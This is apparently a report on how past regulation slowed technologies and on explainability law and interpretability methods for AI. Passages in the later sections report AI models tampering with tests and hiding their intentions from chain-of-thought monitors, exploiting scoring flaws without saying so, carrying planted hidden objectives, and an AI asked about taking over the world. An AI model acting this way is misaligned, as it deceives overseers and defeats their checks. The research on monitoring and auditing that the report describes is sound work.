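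The effect of these policies depends on when transformative AI would otherwise arrive. If AI can replace the best human researchers during 2027, as the most aggressive forecasts predict, a data centre that gets its permit that year will open too late to make a difference. If academic researchers' median estimate of 2042 is closer to the truth, many more data centres will open before then, and a policy that changed the pace of construction for a decade could move the date by years.

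## What did regulation do to the speed of other technologies?

AI laws are too new for anyone to know their effects over a decade. Regulation of older technologies has a longer record, and economists have estimated how some of those technologies would have developed without it. Some slowdowns lasted many years, but in other cases researchers recovered most of the lost progress within a few years.

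### Drugs after 1962

Until 1962, an American company that wanted to sell a new drug had to show it was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object. Then European mothers who had taken the drug thalidomide gave birth to babies with deformities. Congress tightened the law, although the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old one. Companies now also had to prove a drug worked. Congress removed the 180-day limit and let the FDA stop or change clinical trials, long before a drug was ready for sale.

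Companies then introduced far fewer new drugs. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single active formula never sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Perhaps the industry was running out of ideas anyway. To check, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. He assumed that they want a certain stock of drug formulas, N*, which depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year companies close part of the gap between N* and the stock they already have, N:

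n = k × (N* − N)

Here n is the number of new drugs that year, and k is the share of the gap that companies close, which Peltzman put at about two-thirds. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, and it predicted 41 new drugs a year for the years that followed, about 25 more than companies introduced.

Fifteen years of data is not much to base a forecast on. Introductions had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model explains that fall by changes in the market, but a sceptic could see it as the start of a longer decline.

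Britain had not adopted the American rules, so it provides a second check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66% for the later period. He thought this comparison understated the effect, because British companies also sold in the United States and the American law probably led them to drop some drugs too.

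Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases, because they lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He left safety out of this calculation, so it doesn't show whether the law was worth having.

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) describes the decline Peltzman found as sharp and persistent. It also reports that after a 2017 law lowered the barriers to making generic drugs, significantly more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines unusually fast in 2020, which Mulligan thinks produced unprecedented net benefits. The delay an approval system causes therefore depends on how quickly officials choose to work as well as on the law.

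### Stem cells and the limits on federal money

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any kind of tissue. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on them to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with money from other sources.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect by counting how often American and foreign authors cited 16 of the field's founding papers each year. It did the same for founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also took off in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. If the American share of citations fell in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the spread of science to other countries could not explain the fall.

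In 2001, American stem-cell research was 51% lower than this comparison predicted. It was 59% lower in 2002–03 and 29% lower in 2004–07, though by 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. If each year counts equally, American scientists lost nearly three years' worth of follow-on research over the seven years.

The fall in 2001 came surprisingly early. A project takes six months to a year to reach print, so most papers published that year came from work begun before the August announcement. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the November 2000 presidential election, which was not decided until December. Scientists then began to doubt that federal money would come. If this explanation is right, expecting a restriction can slow research before it takes effect. But because the fall started before the policy, it could also have another cause.

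Researchers at the top 25 universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they found other funding. American researchers who worked with foreign colleagues were also set back less. State governments later funded stem-cell research, but little of that money had arrived when the recovery began.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), however, found no overall effect. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, they counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American authors contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference research and slightly more than in other stem-cell research.

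The two results conflict less than they appear to. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers in the first five years, so even a steep early fall hardly changes the decade's total. Both teams found that the United States lagged and then caught up.

The policy also changed where the research happened. American states provided $250 million in 2007, and output rose quickly in the states that had started funding early and declined in those that never did. Almost 30% of the American papers had foreign co-authors. American stem-cell scientists worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones. In the other fields, the ratio was 1.5.

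Restrictive countries such as Germany, France, Italy and Japan, which typically made the research itself illegal, did much worse than the United States. Together they produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 25% of those on RNA interference. Prohibition seems to have kept these countries behind for the whole decade, while withholding public money slowed American researchers for a few years.

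Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between stem cells and RNA interference in the amount of follow-on research worldwide. This is the closest evidence in this record to a measurement of delay at the frontier, and it suggests that the American policy caused little or no delay.

### Two research pauses

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying the new DNA could spread disease. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. That year one of the letter's signatories co-founded Genentech, which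 made human insulin in bacteria in 1978.

The pause therefore lasted seven months for most of the affected work and perhaps two years for the riskiest. It covered only part of the field, and an industry still started almost immediately afterwards.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, to give itself time to write a policy for reviewing such work. The pause lasted more than three years, until NIH lifted it in December 2017 and case-by-case review replaced it.

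Neither pause has a comparison group as good as the one for stem cells, so we know how long they lasted but not how much knowledge they delayed. Berg and his colleagues called for a conference to decide what came next and held it within a year, while the 2014 pause had no deadline and officials took three years to agree on the new policy.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is probably the most commonly cited example of regulation stopping a technology. American utilities built reactors quickly in the 1960s. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, regulators changed safety requirements while many plants were under construction, so builders had to redesign and replace work they had already done.

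But nuclear construction costs didn't rise everywhere. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States and much more slowly in several other countries, and they fell in South Korea. Nuclear plants therefore don't have to become more expensive, and national conditions matter a great deal.

Regulation is only one of those conditions. South Korea also built the same few designs repeatedly, with experienced crews and a state-owned utility. A newer example separates these causes a little. Vogtle 3 in Georgia, an American-designed AP1000 reactor, took about ten years to build, from 2013 to 2023. The first AP1000 in China took more than nine, from 2009 to 2018, under a government that strongly supported nuclear power. Builders struggle with a new design in any country, and American rules can't explain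 most of a delay that also happened in China.

Nuclear power also shows how one delay can lead to more. When a country builds fewer plants, its engineers and suppliers lose practice, which makes the next plant slower and more expensive to build. By the time a government relaxes its rules, the people who knew how to build quickly may have retired.

### European data protection and small companies

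The GDPR, the EU privacy law that held back some AI models in Europe, also affected much smaller software companies. It took effect in May 2018, though companies had known since 2016 that it was coming. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the law drove about a third of available apps out of the store and cut the number of new ones by 47%.

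About 100,000 apps usually left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. In that quarter, 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, left the store, compared with 15.6% of apps that did not. The number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is unlikely to be the main reason.

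The study has no control group, however. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues think the law affected developers everywhere, because anyone with European users has to follow it. That is plausible, and the timing supports it, but it also means the study can't separate the law's effect from that of anything else that affected the whole app market in 2018.

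The million lost apps included good ones, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of new apps also discourages many good ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would reduce app use by about 31% in the long run.

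Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared European technology start-ups with American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. European start-ups closed 26% fewer venture deals a month than the comparison implied. The fall was largest in the first six months, and some of it continued into 2019. Companies that depended heavily on data had a 31% fall, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The journal article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports much smaller effects between 2016 and 2018, when companies knew about the law but did not yet have to follow it.

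Foreign investors pulled back the most. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, found that Americans led 21% fewer deals in the EU, while European investors led 13% fewer, a fall that was not statistically significant. But Americans became more likely to join deals led by European investors, which made up for part of the loss.

These comparisons may overstate how much innovation the world lost. If an investor responds to the law by funding a company in Boston instead of Berlin, Europe loses one deal and the United States gains one, so the gap between them grows by two although the world has lost none. Jia and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared Europe with countries other than the United States, but some of the money could have moved to those countries too.

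Rules unrelated to technology can also discourage innovation. Many French labour laws apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. The economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below that size are less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. They estimate that these laws reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5%.

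### Can strict rules speed innovation up?

Some economists think the right rules can make companies more inventive. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental regulation leads companies to find better methods, and that the savings can cover part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it. This is known as the Porter hypothesis.

Abiri applies it to AI. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that investment flows towards regulated markets, and that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD instead of destroying the car industry. The venture capital data contradict his claim about investment, at least for the 18 months after the GDPR took effect. The car example is stronger, but governments also subsidised electric cars generously, so standards alone don't explain the two companies' rise.

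The Porter hypothesis makes two claims. The modest one, that regulation leads to inventions that help companies comply, has good support. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri cites, concludes that environmental rules can induce innovation in cleaner technologies and generally have small effects on competitiveness. The ambitious claim is that regulation leaves companies better off than they would have been without it. Small effects on competitiveness don't support that claim, but they are evidence against the fear that rules will ruin an industry.

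Regulation can also encourage research by protecting profits. Mulligan finds that making it easier to sell generics discourages companies from inventing new drugs, because they expect to earn less, though he thinks consumers gain overall. So limits on generics probably speed up the invention of new drugs.

Most of this evidence is about the direction of research, but timelines depend on its speed. Stricter emission standards led engineers to work on cleaner engines, but they did not speed up the development of cars in general. A rule that rewards safer AI might likewise draw researchers into safety without much changing when transformative AI arrives.

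### Why some slowdowns last

| Rule | Did work have to wait for permission? | Could it continue elsewhere? | How it ended | Length of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1962 | Yes, before trials and again before sale | Yes, but not for sale to Americans | Still in force | Still large eight years later |
| US limits on stem-cell funding, 2001 | Only if federal money paid | Yes | New president, 2009 | Deep for three years, undetectable by 2007 |
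| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Yes, for some experiments | Hardly, since it was worldwide | Conference in February 1975 | Seven months for most of the work |
| US virus research pause, 2014 | Only if federal money paid | Yes | New review policy, 2017 | Three years for affected projects |
| GDPR, 2018 | No | No, since it covers anyone with EU users | Still in force | Entry of new apps still about half as high a few months later |

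Regulation seems to affect a technology's speed most when it makes permission mandatory. A drug company can't lawfully test a compound on patients without going through the FDA, however much money it has, whereas a stem-cell researcher who lost a federal grant could continue by finding another sponsor.

Moving abroad can help a company avoid rules that apply where the work is done, but not rules that apply where its customers are. For example, the GDPR applies to a developer in Tel Aviv once someone in Germany installs the app. Rules based on where customers are mostly affect products rather than research.

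Strong demand alone does not shorten a slowdown. Drug companies had millions of willing customers after 1962 and still introduced far fewer drugs, because they had no legal way to avoid the FDA. Demand helps when there is a legal way around the regulation, as there was for the wealthy universities, or when the public's need is urgent enough to make officials work faster, as in 2020.

Research can recover under a restriction that has no end date. The stem-cell policy had none, yet American research had recovered two years before President Obama repealed it in March 2009. An end date matters most for a rule that nobody can avoid. Without the Asilomar conference, scientists who had agreed to wait would have had no agreed time to start again.

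### How far this applies to AI

Suppose a licensing law cut the growth rate of AI capability by the same percentage as the 1962 law cut the flow of new drugs. In the earlier worked example, a model's time horizon grows from 16 hours to one month of work in 13.5 months. With the 54% cut that the British comparison implies, that growth would take about 29 months, a delay of 16 months. With the 66% cut from Peltzman's model, the delay would be 26 months.

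The effect of the 1962 drug law is closer to a worst case for AI than to a forecast. A count of new drugs weights each one equally, while the AI frontier depends on the few best models, which companies would give up last. The 1962 law also controlled development from the first human trial onwards, whereas the AI laws now in force require no permission before training. They are more like a drug law that applied only to sales.

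The stem-cell case is a poor guide to AI because the two fields are funded differently. University stem-cell scientists depended on federal money, and $250 million a year from the states made a visible difference. The five largest technology companies together spend that much on capital projects in about two and a half hours. Withholding public research grants would therefore barely affect a frontier AI laboratory. To slow one, a restriction would have to limit what it may do with its own money.

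AI laboratories can move some of their work more easily than biologists can, because they can rent data centres in several countries. But their chips come from a few suppliers that need American export licences, so Washington has power over companies abroad that it never had over stem-cell researchers in Singapore. Smaller governments don't have this power. If Britain or Italy prohibited large training runs, it would most likely lose research with very little loss to the world as a whole, as in the stem-cell data.

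A handful of companies build frontier models, so officials could watch them much more closely than European regulators can watch millions of apps. Losing small newcomers, the GDPR's clearest effect, would have little effect on frontier AI in the next two years but could matter more over a decade. OpenAI and Anthropic were both newcomers once, and Janßen and colleagues' point that success is hard to predict applies to laboratories as well as apps.

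AI also moves much faster than any of these technologies. The stem-cell slowdown was short by the standards of medical research, but at the current pace the time horizon would double nine times during its three worst years. An interruption that would be minor in another field could therefore cover the entire period that forecasters care about. AI companies would probably adapt faster than universities did, since they don't have to wait for grant committees, but lawmakers are no faster than they used to be. In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver began the hearings that led to the drug law, which passed three years later.

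### Why drug-style approval may not fit AI

Several people have proposed an FDA for AI, and the comparison sounds natural because both drugs and AI can do great good and great harm. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, explain what makes drug approval work and ask whether AI has the same features. They define approval regulation as a system that requires a company to test its product and lets a regulator veto the next step based on the results.

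Drug approval requires a clearly defined product. A drug is a molecule, and it stays the same after approval. But developers keep changing AI models through further training, and customers connect them to new tools, so it is hard to say when a model becomes a new product that needs approval. Drug regulators also pool data from thousands of patients who took the same drug, which is much harder when everyone uses a slightly different AI system.

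The regulator must also know what to look for. Doctors understand how drugs damage the liver and can estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways AI can cause harm, let alone their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests to the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug molecule, a model may also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

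Drug trials are also hard to hide because they involve hospitals, patients and outside statisticians, whereas AI companies do most of their testing in-house. A failed drug does no harm if it is never sold, but somebody could steal or misuse an unreleased model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a veto over sales would have come too late to prevent the attack.

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. They note that large training runs use so much computing power that regulators could detect them, and that an industry with few companies is easier to supervise. Some of the obstacles have shrunk since they wrote. Outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, and Illinois has approved a law that requires outside evaluations. Both give outsiders a better view of testing, but neither provides a list of what could go wrong or a score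 that counts as safe.

That gap affects how quickly AI could be approved. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of drug approval is the experiments that come before the decision. Most AI tests take days or weeks, while a clinical trial can take years, so approval could be quick if everyone agreed on which tests a model had to pass. Without that agreement, a cautious regulator could keep asking for more evidence and a compliant one could approve almost anything, so the same statute could delay AI by years or not at all.

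## What do explainability rules demand, and can current AI meet them?

A regulator who doesn't know which tests an AI model should pass might instead require its developer to explain the model. Several laws already require explanations of automated decisions, but people use the word "explain" for three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

Explainability means being able to tell a person why a system produced a particular output, such as a refused loan. Documentation gives the organisation using a system the information needed to operate it properly, such as how accurate it is and where it tends to fail. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally and why.

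### A loan refusal and an agent's 400 actions

Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who scores at least 610 points. An applicant with a low income and some missed payments scores 560. The bank runs the model again with an average payment record in place of hers, and the score rises to 620. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an average payment record, and she can check whether her own record is correct. The bank didn't have to look inside the model, which could be a short formula or a neural network with millions of parameters.

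Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reduce its cloud computing bill. The agent takes 400 actions over six hours, and one of them deletes the only backup of a customer database. The inputs to that action include everything the agent had read and done, so the company has no short list of facts to vary. The company can't easily repeat the run either, because the agent changed the systems it was working on.

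Even if the company could explain each action with 99% reliability, the chance that all 400 explanations were right would be under 2%, assuming errors were independent. And 400 correct explanations still wouldn't show what the agent would do in an untested situation. Predicting that probably requires knowledge of the model's internal workings.

### What the law requires now

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the official commentary,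 more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rule, told lenders that using an algorithm too complex to understand was no defence for failing to give specific reasons.

In Europe, the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, gave her an explanation that didn't match the decision: it told her it had weighted certain data about her equally, and showed her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

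The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. By that reasoning, publishing a model's parameters would not explain its decisions either. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, as the bank did in the loan example. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

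The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a 2023 ruling interpreted this broadly, so a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The scope could still change, because the European Parliament was considering a draft law in August that would amend the GDPR, according to Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*.

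The EU's AI Act adds two duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as credit assessment and recruitment. Article 13, which is mainly a documentation duty, requires providers to supply instructions and make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Under Article 86, people affected by an organisation's decision can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions that are based on a listed high-risk system's output and significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

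Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Because the GDPR already covers many fully automated decisions, Article 86 mainly adds a right to explanation for decisions in which a person relied partly on an AI system. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, these restrictions are likely to limit its practical effect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must let people effectively challenge decisions.

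In July 2026 the European Union postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules. Article 13 will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses the Act lists directly, which include credit assessment according to National Law Review, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 was not among the postponed provisions, so it formally took effect on August 2, 2026. But it probably has little effect until December 2027, when the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore use an unchanged credit-scoring model for years without being subject to Article 86.

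| Duty | Who gets the explanation | What triggers it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse-action notice | Credit applicant | A lender refuses an application | Now |
| GDPR access right | Person affected | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | A provider supplies a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
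| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | An organisation relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision with significant effects | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |

### Do these duties reach the training of frontier models?

None of these explainability rules covers AI development before release. The American rule applies to credit, and the GDPR's explanation right applies to decisions about a particular person. The European Commission states that the AI Act as a whole does not apply to research, development and prototyping before a system or model is released.

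Some lawyers argue that a company puts a new model "into service" by using it in-house, which would end the exclusion before any public release. Even if they are right, Articles 13 and 86 would cover the model only in high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Writing code for the next model is not a high-risk use.

The closest thing to a duty to explain frontier AI comes from the 2026 amendments, which let the European AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. This new power covers systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, which should include the leading chatbots. But it applies to systems a company offers or uses, not to training runs, and the law does not define how deep the explanation must go. The Act's separate duties on developers of the largest models, described earlier, mostly concern testing and risk management,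 and a developer can fulfil them without understanding how the model works internally.

### Changing the inputs

The simplest method is the one the bank used. The lender takes the application, changes one input, runs the model again and looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Researchers call the result a counterfactual explanation. These are the scores for all the combinations of the applicant's data and an average applicant's data:

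| Income | Payment record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 640 | Approve |
| Hers | Average | 620 | Approve |
| Average | Hers | 600 | Refuse |
| Hers | Hers | 560 | Refuse |

An average payment record would have got her the loan, but an average income would not. The bank can easily check whether this explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model did, by rerunning the same model on the changed application. The explanation is true if the score crosses 610 with the average payment record but not with the average income.

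A true statement can still mislead, because several different changes may reverse a decision and the lender chooses which to report. A model could use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, and the lender would not discover this by varying only income and payment record. The method also does not show why missed payments and low income together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

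Testing whether a change to the input changes the decision works less well for a language model that reads documents. A bank could remove one letter from an applicant's file and see whether the recommendation changes, but it can't try every possible edit of a 50-page file. Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the bank would have to repeat each test many times.

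### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Attribution methods give each input a share of the responsibility for the output. The best known uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of other inputs that have already changed from the average applicant's values to hers, v(S) is the score after those changes, and the sum covers every possible S. The method switches the inputs to her values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

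Two inputs can be switched in two orders. Switching income lowers the score by 20 points if it is switched first and 40 if it is switched second, so its Shapley value is the average, −30. Switching the payment record lowers the score by 40 or 60 points, which gives −50. Together they account for the full 80-point gap between the average score and hers. A lender can list the inputs with the largest negative values as its reasons for refusal.

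These numbers depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. The American commentary lets lenders compare an applicant either with all applicants or with those who barely passed, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give different main reasons. Calculating the numbers exactly can also take too much computation, because each additional input doubles the number of combinations. Twenty inputs have more than a million, so most software estimates the values from a sample.

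Researchers test attributions by removing the inputs with the highest attribution values and checking whether the output changes more than when they remove inputs at random. They also scramble the model's parameters, which should change a faithful explanation. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for images produced nearly the same explanations after scrambling.

Companies can also deceive these methods. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real data but not on the artificial examples that two attribution tools, LIME and SHAP, generate to probe a model. The tools then gave harmless reasons for its decisions. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably complex models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing on some basic questions, such as whether a small increase in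 an input would raise the output. An auditor who can rerun the model is better off answering such questions by testing it directly.

### Looking inside the model

The methods so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers record the activity of its internal units, but a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. To separate them, researchers train a second network to rebuild the activity from a much larger set of "features", allowing only a few to be active at once. They then label each feature, for example "Texas", based on the texts that activate it. A circuit is a chain of features that influence one another as the model produces an answer.

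Anthropic applied this approach to its Claude 3.5 Haiku model in March 2025. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. Such interventions are the strongest available test of whether an internal explanation is faithful, because a wrong account of the circuit would usually predict the wrong result.

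The same research shows why asking a model to explain itself is unreliable. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Like Dun & Bradstreet's explanation, this was plausible but didn't describe the actual calculation.

Coverage was the main weakness. Anthropic traced circuits in a simplified copy of the model, which predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The researchers reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a person needed a few hours to understand one prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours per action, one person would need about 30 working weeks to study the agent's 400 actions and, at the same success rate, would understand about 100 of them. AI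 assistants can probably cut the hours, but the share of prompts that can be explained depends on the method as well as the labour.

Features have also done poorly at some practical jobs. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team tried using them to detect harmful requests. A probe, a much simpler tool that learns to recognise one thing from the model's internal activity, worked better, and the team moved its effort away from this kind of feature research. A probe can be useful without explaining how the model works.

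In an encouraging experiment that year, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal for an inspector, but the company had planted the flaw, and the teams knew there was probably something to find.

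Anthropic's July 2026 work on verbalizable representations deals with internal states that a model can put into words. Text is much easier for an auditor to read than lists of features, but researchers have to check a description of an internal state the same way they check a circuit, by changing the state and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. A model may also have states that it can't put into words, which an auditor relying on these descriptions would miss.

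### Reading the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It is the only one of these sources of evidence that naturally grows as an agent does more work. A person or a second AI model, called a monitor, reads it and flags signs of deception or other misbehaviour.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested the faithfulness of models' chains of thought by giving them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their chains of thought mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

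OpenAI's results from the same year look much better. Its researchers studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. But when the researchers trained the model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

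Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but a complicated scheme takes several steps to work out. METR found in August 2025 that when models had to reason in order to use a clue, their written reasoning almost always revealed it. This is encouraging for monitoring agents, because dangerous plans are likely to be complicated. It is less useful for explaining a single decision, which might depend on a prejudice the model never had to spell out.

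Even a 95% detection rate doesn't explain why a model acted as it did. If an agent misbehaved in one of every 1,000 sessions, a company running a million sessions a day would miss 50 of the 1,000 bad ones each day. The rate was also measured on a model that had not learned to evade its monitor.

Models' written reasoning can become harder to monitor as developers change how they train them. In July 2025, researchers from several leading companies and institutes jointly called its monitorability a fragile opportunity, because models might learn to reason in ways that people can't read, or without writing anything. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. This is only one model, but it was OpenAI's flagship and the first that the company classed as Critical for cybersecurity, so the decline occurred in a model where monitoring was most needed.

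### Which duties can companies meet?

A lender that uses a conventional scoring model with a few dozen inputs can meet all four duties today. It can run the model on changed applications, check its stated reasons and describe the system's accuracy in a manual. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy in its defence, not technical difficulty.

Article 13 will also be manageable for most providers if regulators accept documentation as sufficient. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, concludes that providers can generally meet the requirement that users be able to interpret a system's output by describing its characteristics, capabilities and limits. He thinks some fields may need models that people can understand directly, or explanation tools applied afterwards. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the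 project's supporters, would benefit from this less demanding interpretation, though the article's wording does allow for an "appropriate" degree of transparency.

The duties become much harder to meet if a bank lets a general-purpose language model read an applicant's bank statements and letters and recommend a decision. The model will readily write four reasons for a refusal that would look like a valid American notice. But a bank that forwards them meets the duty only in form, because those factors may not have caused the refusal, and the European ruling requires the principles the company actually applied. The bank could instead rerun the model, leaving out one document at a time, and report only the effects it had confirmed. That would be honest, but it could miss the factor that mattered most.

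When an agent contributes to a decision, its role is easier to explain under Article 86 because a log of its actions can show, for example, that it gathered the documents and recommended refusal before an employee signed. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain because they may be spread over hundreds of steps. If the employee approved the recommendation without much thought, there may be no other reasons to report.

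No company can explain a frontier model's internal workings well enough to predict how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can trace some circuits, find some planted flaws and catch much of the misbehaviour that a model writes down. No law in force requires more than this, though some people have proposed requiring a much fuller explanation before anyone can build advanced AI.

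## Would an explainability requirement slow advanced AI, or only redirect it?

An explainability requirement could delay advanced AI by a few days to many years, depending on what developers would have to show and when. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, argued for one in *Require AGI to be Explainable* (2023), on his blog Bayesian Investor. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) He hoped the rule would steer companies away from the kinds of AI that are hardest to control.

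### McCluskey's alternative to a pause

Five months earlier, in *Pause AI Development?* (2023), McCluskey liked the basic idea of a pause but was dissatisfied with every specific plan he could think of. An explainability rule had a political advantage, because many people already want software to explain decisions such as loan refusals. He suspects that much of this demand comes from rejected applicants looking for someone to blame, and he doesn't think it would justify "possibly crippling AI progress" by itself. But the demand could help pass a rule that also reduces the risk of an AI turning against people.

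He wants inspectors to change something and see whether the AI's answer changes, as the bank did with the loan applicant's payment record, rather than ask the AI how it reached its answer. Specialised AI systems that people had thoroughly vetted would choose what to change. Suppose an AI has to decide whether a leather oak, which rarely grows above ten feet, is a bush or a tree. Changing the AI's estimate of the plant's height would be informative, if inspectors could find that estimate inside the model, whereas changing the photo one pixel at a time would produce a uselessly long list of results. Inspectors could also check whether a recent question about Christmas trees affects the answer. Developers who had to document such quirks would probably try to remove them, which would make their systems easier to predict.

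McCluskey's harder example is an AI that answers "no" when someone asks if it plans to take over the world. It might have a moral objection, or it might expect to fail. Rewording the question wouldn't distinguish the two. Inspectors would have to find the AI's belief about its chances, alter it and ask again. He doesn't know whether this is feasible, and he worries that an AI that suddenly expected to win might try. He would still rather it tried during a test than at some unexpected time.

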